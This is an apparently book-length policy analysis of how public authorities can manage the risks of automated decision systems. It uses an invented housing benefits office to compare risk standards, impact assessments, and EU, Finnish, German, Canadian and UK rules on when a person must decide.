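Paragraphs 6 to 8 add a duty to test, which ISO 31000 lacks. The provider must test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and may do some of the testing in real-world conditions. A provider that had set a limit of 2% for wrongful refusals could not raise it to 5% after seeing a result of 4%. Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider effects on children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets providers with risk management duties under other EU laws combine the procedures.

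### Other standards for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have adapted ISO 31000 to AI in ISO/IEC 23894. According to *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the standard keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI where necessary, with annexes on common objectives, sources of risk and the stages of a system's life. It will help staff who do not know where to look for faults. But it is still guidance, and the purpose it gives for risk management, "the creation and protection of value", does not settle whose losses count.

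The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in January 2023, comes closer to the tenant's point of view because it covers harm to people and the environment as well as to organisations. It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate.

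ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and an independent auditor can certify an organisation against it. Certification appeals to authorities that want evidence to show a regulator. However, the European Commission found the standard unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and its overall objective. A well-run, certified supplier may therefore still sell software that is too dangerous for tenants.

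The EU prefers standards written for the Act, called harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's *Official Journal*, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirements. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) suggested that providers could use ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework as a rough guide in the meantime, although neither would give them that presumption. He expected the European standard to resemble them but warned that it might not.

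The draft that has since appeared, prEN 18228:2026, draws more on product safety. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, are writing it through a joint committee, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the draft as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" and confines ISO 31000 to a non-binding annex. Risk means the probability and severity of harm, as in the AI Act. The definitions reproduced in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* also count any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. They allow people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood to be treated as a vulnerable group, which would include many housing benefit claimants.

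The drafters also took an order of preference for controls from product safety. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) says a provider should first make the design safe, then add protective measures, and rely on instructions and training last. VDE, a German engineering association that sells consultancy on the subject, thinks Article 9 sets no such order. That seems slightly too strong, since paragraph 5 reserves control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The order still suits benefits software, because adding a warning to the manual is cheaper for suppliers than repairing a calculation.

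The draft is much less definite about how much risk is acceptable. Providers must establish objective criteria for this, but the draft specifies no levels. For example, two suppliers of housing benefit software could apparently both comply if one accepted wrongful refusals in 1% of refused claims, the other accepted them in 5%, and each documented its reasons. In an office that refuses 20,000 claims a year, the first limit would permit 200 wrongful refusals and the second 1,000.

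In early December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, began in May. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the AI Act's duties for benefits software begin. The Commission must still assess the finished text before publishing the standard's reference.

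That date could slip. A companion standard on quality management failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). They can also now skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but a good objection might have no effect on the first version that providers can rely on.

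### Making people's rights the objective

The European Data Protection Supervisor has tried to keep ISO 31000's process but change whose risk it measures. Its November 2025 guidance, for EU institutions that use AI to process personal data, assumes that an institution's objective is to prevent that processing from impeding people's fundamental rights. Institutions are to assess the material or non-material harm to the person. If the benefits office worked this way, it would count the 20 lost homes in full in its risk register, and the £10,000 in compensation would not affect the assessment. In the guidance's sample risk matrix, a very significant harm is a very high risk even when it is unlikely.

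Software developers find it hard to look for interference with rights, so the EDPS requires staff to guard against breaches of data protection law instead, such as inaccurate or insecure personal data. This is practical, but it misses some unlawful decisions. For example, software that rejects every late claim fetters the council's discretion, so its refusals could be unlawful even if the data it uses are accurate, secure and no more extensive than necessary. A general statute on administrative decisions should treat any unlawful decision as the event to guard against.

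Changing the objective settles whose harm counts but not how much harm is acceptable, because the guidance lets institutions analyse and evaluate each risk "in line with their own risk criteria". The EDPS adds two safeguards. An institution must comply with data protection law whatever its risk assessment shows, and if it cannot reduce a risk by reasonable means, it must find another solution and consult the EDPS. This gives an outsider a say in the hardest cases, but the institution itself decides which cases those are. Legislators could still easily copy the EDPS's change of objective, and it would make ISO 31000 far more suitable for a benefits office, provided that somebody outside the office set the limits on acceptable harm.

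### Paid access, private drafting and value judgements

People should not have to buy the rules that govern decisions about them. DIN's edition of the draft European standard starts at €173.40, and ISO charges for ISO 31000. NIST provides its framework for free, so charging is not inevitable, though standards bodies use sales to fund their work.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts this, but maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the *Official Journal* publishes a reference to it. Until then, the Commission refuses access to preparatory documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. A tenants' charity can comment during the public enquiry, but on this view it gains a legal right to see the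 text only when it is too late to change it. The ruling would not obviously help a tenant whose national parliament had cited ISO 31000, so a statute that cites the standard should also require the government to obtain a licence and publish the text free of charge.

Critics also object to private bodies drafting the standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was "not responsible" for the content CEN and CENELEC produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

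The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman was more accommodating than its earlier letter. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking each standard before publishing a reference to it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It defended industry's large role, saying that companies have the technical expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the results may not be representative. A headcount is also a weak measure of influence, because charities, unlike companies, usually cannot pay someone to attend every meeting.

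*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could press the standards bodies to be more open.

Greater openness would not resolve the objection about value judgements. The draft European standard defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Neither engineers nor software suppliers have special knowledge of those values. JTC 21 left providers to set the acceptable levels of risk. It thereby avoided inventing a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals for the whole of Europe, which was probably wise, but it left the decision to the company that would have to pay for any improvement. Officials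 who buy the software could demand a stricter limit in the contract, if they know to ask for one and have the money.

Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate, although it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. A national legislature has more freedom with its own benefits system. It can let technical committees work out how many closed claims an office must test to measure its rate of wrongful refusals. But the highest rate at which an office may keep using the software is a political choice, so the legislature or a minister accountable to it should set that limit.

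## Assessing the risks of a decision system

Before the benefits office can check whether its software exceeds a limit on wrongful refusals, its staff must work out what could go wrong, who could be harmed and how badly. They should start while they can still change the design or abandon the project.

### The team and its first task

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) to help public bodies and companies assess how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This non-binding method recommends a team with technical and non-technical members, because a developer who knows how the program handles a missing wage record may not know what happens to a family whose rent goes unpaid. The benefits office would need at least a developer, a benefits lawyer, an official who handles claims, another who handles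 appeals, and a manager with the power to stop the project.

The team should also consult tenants, especially those who face the greatest risk or have the least influence over the design. The Council of Europe asks team members to consider how their backgrounds limit what they notice. Someone on a monthly salary may not realise that a cleaner with three employers gets three payslips on different dates.

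The team then describes the system's purpose, its data, the decisions it makes alone, the points where a person steps in, the people it affects, and who is responsible for each part. This step alone can reveal a serious risk, because an authority that doesn't know which rules its software applies cannot tell whether the software is lawful. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) reports that when the Irish tax authority began replacing its computer system in the 1990s, it left one part on the old machines because nobody understood the code. Eventually nobody who worked there knew the tax laws in that code either, although the laws were still in force.

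### Finding the risks

The EDPS divides a risk into a source, an event, a consequence and a control. At the benefits office, late wage data are a source. The event is that the software calculates an award from the previous month's wages, and the consequence is that a tenant cannot pay her full rent. Staff could not tell from an entry that said only "inaccurate data" whether to change the data supply, the calculation or the way the office treats tenants in arrears.

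Complaints can reveal risks, but they miss most errors. Bannister and Connolly observe that recruitment software which rejects an outstanding applicant never receives evidence of its mistake. Likewise, if a wrongly refused tenant doesn't appeal, her file looks the same as that of a tenant the office refused correctly. The team should therefore recheck a random sample of closed claims, including refusals.

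Sampling is much less useful for finding rare but severe harms. If 20 claims in 100,000 end with someone losing their home, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about four times out of five. The team is more likely to hear of such cases from advice charities, landlords and homelessness officers.

### Judging severity and likelihood

The Council of Europe defines severity by the gravity of the harm, its scope (including how many people it affects and for how long) and its reversibility. A £300 shortfall every month for a year is more severe than the same shortfall in a single month, and an eviction is harder to reverse than a shortfall that the office can repay. In Arkansas, a nurse-led assessment in 2008 gave a disabled woman 56 hours of home care a week, but in 2016 an algorithm gave her 32. A legal challenge later succeeded, but Bannister and Connolly say that the algorithm had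 already irreparably damaged many people's lives.

Vulnerability affects severity in two ways. A £300 error harms a tenant without savings more than one who can borrow from her parents. Some groups are also more exposed to errors. The Council of Europe gives the example of poorer people when a model allocates public benefits.

Lawfulness should not be on the severity scale. The office may not use software that fetters its discretion over late claims, even if this affects only three tenants a year. A score can help staff decide which unlawful rule to fix first, but they must fix all of them.

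The EDPS matrix has four levels of likelihood and four of severity, and each institution must define them. The table below uses the matrix's ratings with invented thresholds for the benefits office. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens during a year of use.

| Likelihood | Very limited: no tenant loses money | Limited: up to £500 each, for up to three months, and fewer than 500 tenants | Significant: beyond any of those limits, or mainly affecting a vulnerable group | Very significant: later payment cannot fully repair the harm |
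|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: 75% or more | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| High: 25% to under 75% | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| Low: 5% to under 25% | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Unlikely: under 5% | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |

To improve the score for a lost home, the office has to remove the risk or change what happens to the tenant after an error, for example by continuing to pay her while she appeals. As the last column shows, making the loss less likely does not improve the score.

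### The risk register

The office's register might contain the following five risks, with likelihood and then severity in brackets. Staff have traced the lost homes to outright refusals, so they rate the smaller shortages caused by late wage data as significant rather than very significant.

| Risk | Source | Event | Consequence | Score | Treatment | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
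| Wrong income data | Some employers' wage data arrive a month late | The software uses the previous month's wages | 1,000 tenants a year lose about £300 each | Very high (very high, significant) | Add human review: an official settles conflicts between income figures | High (very high, limited) |
| A rule that misstates the law | A programmer wrote a fixed 30-day limit where the law gives discretion | The software refuses all 400 late claims in a year | Some tenants with a good reason for the delay lose their homes | Very high (very high, very significant) | Narrow the system's task: only an official can refuse a late claim, and payments continue during any appeal | High (low, significant) |
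| Worse errors for one group | A proposed fraud model learns from past investigations | It refuses valid claims from disabled tenants twice as often as others | Discrimination, and some lost homes | Very high (high, very significant) | Do not build it: choose claims for fraud checks at random | Low (unlikely, limited) |
| Changed circumstances after launch | A large employer switches from monthly to weekly pay | The software mistakes one week's pay for a month's | The office overpays 200 tenants, who later owe more than £500 each | High (low, significant) | Compare each employer's average pay with the previous month's, and pause affected claims if it jumps | Medium (low, limited) |
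| Officials who approve everything | Officials have too many claims and see a suggested answer | They confirm it without checking | Wage errors remain, but tenants are told that a person decided | Very high (high, significant) | Give officials fewer claims, and test them with claims that contain known errors | High (low, significant) |

Human review suits the wage-data problem because an official can ask for the latest payslip. Suppose the software sends officials 3,000 claims a year with conflicting figures, or about 12 each working day, including all 1,000 wrong ones. If officials correct 900, the remaining 100 fall within the "limited" column. If they approve nearly everything and correct only 300, 700 errors remain and the score is still very high. The residual score for wrong income data is therefore a guess until the office measures how well its officials review claims.

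Handing the late claims to officials restores the discretion that the law requires, but officials can also make mistakes. Continuing the payments lowers the severity of a mistake, because an independent tribunal can consider the case before the tenant loses any money. However, some tenants will owe several months' payments if they lose, and the office needs a legal power to keep paying them until the tribunal decides.

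The team tested the proposed fraud model on 10,000 closed claims that staff had confirmed as valid. The model would have refused 20 of the 1,000 claims from disabled tenants (2%) and 90 of the other 9,000 (1%). The overall refusal rate of 1.1% does not show this difference.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose matching human involvement to risk, so that people take part in medium- and high-risk decisions and only monitor low-risk ones. This is a reasonable default, but an official who checks the fraud model's refusals one file at a time will not see that it discriminates against disabled tenants, so the office should drop the model instead. The Council of Europe suggests that teams start with the "zero questions": whether existing methods would do the job better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the office has enough staff to control the risks.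 Random checks would catch less fraud per check than a good model, but they would not single out disabled tenants.

### Faults in the risk matrix

Risk matrices look more precise than they are. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can share a rating. For example, late wage data cost the office's tenants £300,000 a year and score "very high", the same rating that a fault costing 40,000 tenants £12 million would receive.

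A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 70% chance that 480 tenants lose £480 each is an expected loss of about £161,000, and the office's table rates it "high". A 30% chance that 500 tenants lose £100 each is an expected loss of £15,000, but the table rates it "very high" because it reaches the threshold of 500 tenants. Staff who followed the ratings would deal with the smaller expected loss first.

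Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. Errors in benefits decisions probably follow this pattern, causing many small underpayments and a few evictions. The categories are also subjective, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same pair of risks. One team member might think compensation fully makes up for two months in temporary accommodation, while another thinks nothing can.

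The EDPS describes risk as likelihood times impact, but numbering its levels from 1 to 4 and multiplying them does not reproduce the ratings in its matrix. An unlikely, very significant harm and a limited harm of low likelihood both score 4, yet the matrix rates the first "very high" and the second "medium".

That difference is defensible because nobody has agreed how many £300 shortages equal one lost home. Cox's calculations assume that people can multiply frequency by severity, which works for money but much less well for rights. The office may reasonably put evictions first regardless of the arithmetic, provided it explains this choice. Cox also advises using matrices only with careful explanations of the judgements they contain.

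*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing such matrices with fully quantitative assessments that use ranges and probability distributions. The office can do this for its common errors. If staff recheck 1,000 random claims and find 10 errors caused by late wages, the best estimate is 1,000 such errors a year, with a 95% range of roughly 500 to 1,800. That range is wide, but nearly all of it is above the threshold for a significant harm. The register should show the range beside the rating so that managers can see how much the rating depends on which claims were sampled.

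Stated thresholds also make it harder to adjust a rating to suit the project. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, for example, ties its likelihood categories to numerical ranges such as 5–25%. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested different designs in two online experiments on imaginary flood risks with 2,699 people. People did not always understand risks better from a matrix than from a short text. Where the categories rose steeply, labels such as 1, 5 and 25 helped more than 1, 2 and 3. The office should therefore give managers a sentence with the actual numbers as well as the coloured table.

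### What Article 27 and HUDERIA add

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain organisations first use a high-risk AI system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance. As RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* sets out, the assessment must describe:

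- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty falls on the deployer, so it covers problems that a supplier cannot fix. If the benefits office has too few officials to review 3,000 claims, it should disclose the shortage when it describes its human oversight honestly. The office must update the assessment when it is out of date and send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

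The duty has large gaps, however. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes it as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval before launch, a rating of likelihood or severity, or a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also does not require the office to consult tenants, although *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that Recital 96 suggests involving the people concerned. The Act would cover the proposed fraud model, but probably not Robodebt's averaging or a program that only applied the fixed 30-day rule.

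Reusing parts of its data protection impact assessment may save the office work, but it can also narrow the inquiry. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises applicants for EU research funding and is not official EU guidance. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports that Mantelero argues data protection assessments in practice give other rights limited attention, and that Mantelero rates each right separately instead of combining them into one number. An average could hide a serious effect on one right from the benefits office. If a system scored 1 out of 4 for its effects on three rights and 4 for its effect on housing, the average would be only 1.75.

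The Article 27 duty applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to test the draft. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation on the template. Authorities can already use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases and is aimed especially at public bodies.

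HUDERIA covers more of the decisions that Article 27 leaves open. Its four parts are an analysis of the context, consultation with the people concerned, an assessment of the impacts, and a plan to reduce them. The team can stop after the first part if the system poses little risk, or if its use would be incompatible with human rights. For harms that remain, the Council of Europe suggests first trying to avoid them, then reducing them, then restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating people only as a last resort. Under this order, the office could not treat £2,000 in compensation as an adequate plan for evictions.

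HUDERIA's weakness is its flexibility. Users can change the order of the parts, leave some out and choose their own way of combining likelihood with severity. A legislature could keep much of that flexibility but require every authority to answer the zero questions in writing and publish the answers before it signs a contract. The authority would then have described at least one alternative to the software while rejecting the project would still cost very little.

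### Signs of a poor assessment

The date of a risk assessment is often the easiest thing to check. If the assessment team began work after the office had bought the software, rejecting the system was probably never a serious option. An auditor can also review several assessments from the same authority. If none of them changed a design or stopped a project, either the projects were unusually sound from the start or the assessments have no influence.

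Entries in the consequences column such as "reputational damage" and "legal challenge" describe harm to the office. The column should also include harm to the people affected, such as a tenant who cannot pay her rent. An assessment copied from a supplier or another council may describe the wrong tenants. Article 27 lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but the office still needs to check whether its own claimants and wage data are similar.

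Auditors should be most suspicious of residual risk scores. A risk's rating often falls from "very high" to "low" because someone has written "human review" in the treatment column, without saying how many officials will do the review, how long they will have for each claim, or how many errors they found in a test. Auditors should ask for the evidence behind each reduction and restore the original score if there is none.

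## Which kinds of decision must be left to a person

The benefits office assigned late claims and conflicting income figures to officials because of its own risk assessment. A legislature can make that choice in advance by barring software from certain kinds of decision, however well the software performs. Finland and Germany do this for decisions that involve discretion. Canada's federal government scores each project and requires a human decision above a certain score. Under EU data protection law, the test is how seriously the decision affects the person. These tests often lead to different results for the same claim.

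### Discretion in Finland and Germany

Finland had no general law on automated decisions before 2023, although its tax and social insurance authorities already made them in large numbers. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) reports that the Parliamentary Ombudsman and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had found serious problems with people's legal remedies and civil servants' liability. Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act.

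Section 53e of that Act lets software decide a case if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, which excludes machine-learned models. Under this law, an official at the benefits office could accept that a tenant's stay in hospital was a good reason for claiming late, and software could then calculate and issue her award. Software could not refuse her claim on the ground that 30 days had passed.

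A Finnish authority must also make a formal decision before it puts the automation into use. Kela's housing-allowance record, for example, names the head of unit, so a tenant can find out who answers for the rules even though no official looked at her claim.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is latitude in applying a vague legal term that courts review only lightly. German courts rarely recognise such a margin, so section 35a reserves fewer decisions for people than it first appears to. For example, a benefit might be reduced if the tenant lives with someone "as a couple". Deciding whether the tenant does so takes judgement, even though the official then has no choice about the result. Finland's wording would leave that question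 to a person, while Germany's might not.

The two countries also differ on technology. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that the German provision, Section 35a, leaves room for systems that learn from data, which may make their decisions harder to predict. But Section 35a does not govern German social benefits. Under the social code, software may decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the tax code has its own rules for selecting cases for officials.

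A discretion test is easy to explain and follows the substantive law closely, but an authority can get round it. The benefits office could list good reasons for a late claim, such as illness, bereavement and fire, program the software to refuse everyone else, and then might argue that it had considered the matter in advance. A tenant whose landlord had withheld her post would lose the individual consideration she was entitled to under the statute. The test also protects people only as far as the underlying law gives somebody a choice. Parliament could reach the same result openly by replacing the discretion with a strict 30-day limit, which software could then apply.

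### Canada's points system

Canada's directive on automated decisions covers about 97 federal institutions, though not the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute excludes it. Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. In late 2024 it had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

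The department's percentage of the 169 risk points determines the system's impact level:

| Level | Share of risk points | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let software decide at Levels I and II without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person had to intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. The head of the department had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV system.

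The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its consultation proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. For the lower levels, it added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions. The aims listed in the government's *Progress on AI in government* include more transparency and better testing, but no change to who decides at each level. The Secretariat's 2026 guidance confirms that human involvement still increases with the level, so the requirement for a human final decision very probably still starts at Level III.

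Suppose the benefits office were a federal department and its software scored 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%. That is Level III, so an official would have to make every final decision. The tool deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. Raising its mitigation score from 60 to 62 would therefore lower its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system to Level II, where a person would no longer have to decide the 100,000 claims a year.

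Some of the mitigation points have little to do with that question. Departments earn them for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures, such as keeping an audit trail. An audit trail helps staff trace a wrongful refusal, but it does not make the refusal less harmful. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 87% and receive the full deduction.

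The risk score has a similar weakness, because it adds up very different things. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact on people, rights and the environment. A system could receive all 60 points for impact and type of decision and still reach only 36%, or Level II, if its other answers scored nothing. No real system would score quite like that, but the example shows that serious harm to people does not by itself require a person to make the decision. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat chose the weights by judging how significant each question was relative to the others.

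Staff must also give a single answer to each question, even when the effects of a system's decisions vary. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether a decision's impacts are reversible, with four options from "reversible" to "irreversible". At the benefits office, most errors cost money that the office can repay, but a few cause someone to lose her home. An official thinking of the typical claim will choose a different answer from one thinking of the worst.

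The tool's clearest mistake is its requirement that staff select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the office gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on the risk questions it can give an office a lower score for knowing less. If the office could not answer questions that would have added 6 of its 90 points, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and fall to Level II without any mitigation. If it had investigated and found the problems, it would remain at Level III.

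The instruction applies both to the assessment a department completes at the start of design and to the one it must complete before launch. The Secretariat could defend it for the first, since staff cannot know everything at that stage and must reassess later. Scoring every gap at the maximum might also tempt staff to guess. The tool should score an unknown risk as low only during design, and give it the highest score if nobody has found the answer by launch.

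### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing housing benefit clearly has a legal effect. The right applies even if the software is simple. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a factory that automatically sets a worker's pay for each shift from data on his productivity. Finland's law would treat such a formula as ideal for automation.

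Article 22 has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Consent means little when a tenant needs the money for rent, and housing benefit is not a contract, so a public authority will normally rely on legal authorisation. Legislatures have used this exception generously. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, notes that French law requires human intervention in decisions with notable effects on a person's life, except in individual administrative decisions. A benefits office's decisions are therefore exempt from this requirement. However, France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that whoever is responsible for such a system must be able to explain its workings to the person concerned.

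Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions or only lets people object to them. De Cooman counts this among four controversies at issue in the SCHUFA case. The distinction matters because a prohibition binds the office even if nobody complains.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle on such decisions.

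Before this ruling, people could divide the process into processing data, profiling a person and then making a decision about her. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, makes the same division in its account of the strict position. The Court saw that this division could leave the borrower with no remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

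The judgment concerned contracts between borrowers and lenders, but its reasoning would seem to cover a supplier that sells risk scores to a benefits office. It is less clear how heavily officials must rely on a score for the reasoning to apply. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself establish strong reliance. If officials refuse 95% of the claims that a supplier's model flags, they might have reached the same result on most of those claims after reading the files carefully. A court would need to know what else they had considered.

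Authorities have a reason to describe their software as only preparing decisions. When campaigners challenged the British Home Office's tool for sorting visa applications, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". *When is a decision automated* reports that the Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, and that the details of the algorithm are still unknown. The SCHUFA judgment weakens that defence in the EU. British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

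### Britain's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. Software can now make most significant decisions alone if the organisation has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards, which include human intervention on request. The new articles also let ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could move the boundary between automated and human decisions without a new Act.

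Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* distinguishes this relaxed position from the stricter rules for special category data, such as information about health. An organisation that uses such data for a significant automated decision needs either the person's explicit consent or a legal or contractual ground together with a substantial public interest. The benefits office may need to know about a tenant's disability to calculate her award. If a tenth of its 100,000 yearly claims involve such information, 10,000 come under the stricter rules, even though the same program decides all of them. Disabled tenants gain protection, but they may also wait longer if the office sends their claims to officials as a precaution.

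The reform does not give councils the separate legal power they need before a computer can decide housing benefit claims. A council that read only the data protection rules might conclude that it could automate refusals, and a tribunal might then rule that no one had lawfully made them.

### The benefits office under each test

The table shows how the tests apply to five decisions at the invented office. It assumes a Canadian score of 90 points with no deduction and treats the software as a single project.

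| Decision | Discretion (Finland) | Score (Canada) | Effect (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate an award from undisputed figures | Software may decide | A person decides | Software may decide if a law authorises it with safeguards |
| Settle a conflict between two income figures | A person settles it, then software may calculate | A person decides | As above |
| Refuse a late claim | A person decides | A person decides | As above |
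| Refuse a claim because of a learned fraud score | Software may not decide | A person decides | As above |
| Ask a tenant rated high risk for more evidence | Probably outside the test, because the claim is still open | Software may ask, but a person decides the claim | Covered if the request itself affects her significantly |

The workloads would differ greatly. Under Finland's test, officials would consider 400 late claims and 3,000 with conflicting figures. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 1,130 hours a year, less than one full-time post. Canada's Level III would require a human decision on all 100,000 claims, which would take about 33,000 hours, or 22 posts. Level II would not require any human decisions. Article 22 would cover all 100,000 claims, but if a statute authorised the automated decisions, officials might see only the claims of tenants who asked them to.

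The Canadian result also depends on how the office divides its software into systems. If the office bought the award calculator separately from the program that handles late claims, the calculator might be exempt from the questionnaire, because the directive does not cover simple calculations. That would be sensible for the arithmetic, but a department could also divide a risky system into parts that each score less than the whole. An assessor should therefore score all the software that contributes to one decision as a single system.

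None of these tests closely matches where the office makes errors. Finland's test would send officials the 1,000 errors caused by late wage data, because the figures conflict, but most of the other 3,000 arise in claims that involve no discretion, so the software would still decide them. Canada's Level III requires an official to approve every claim, but an official who must approve 400 each working day will probably miss many of the errors.

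The tests also have different purposes. A discretion test protects a choice that the statute gave to someone. An effect test is better for deciding who should get notice, reasons and a way to object, since a tenant refused by simple arithmetic needs those as much as anyone. Canada's score would be useful for deciding how much testing and outside review a system needs, because those can increase gradually with risk, but it is a poor way to decide whether a person must make the decision, because a single point can change the answer. The discretion and effect tests don't conflict, so a legislature can adopt both.

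### Equal treatment and the case for a person

There are reasons to leave a decision to a person even where software would be more accurate. The tenant may want someone to listen to her and understand why she was late. She may also think it wrong for a state to take away her rent money without any official accepting responsibility. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles that people can serve in automated systems, including correcting errors, protecting dignity and bearing responsibility. They want legislators to decide which role a person should serve and regulate the whole system of people and software accordingly.

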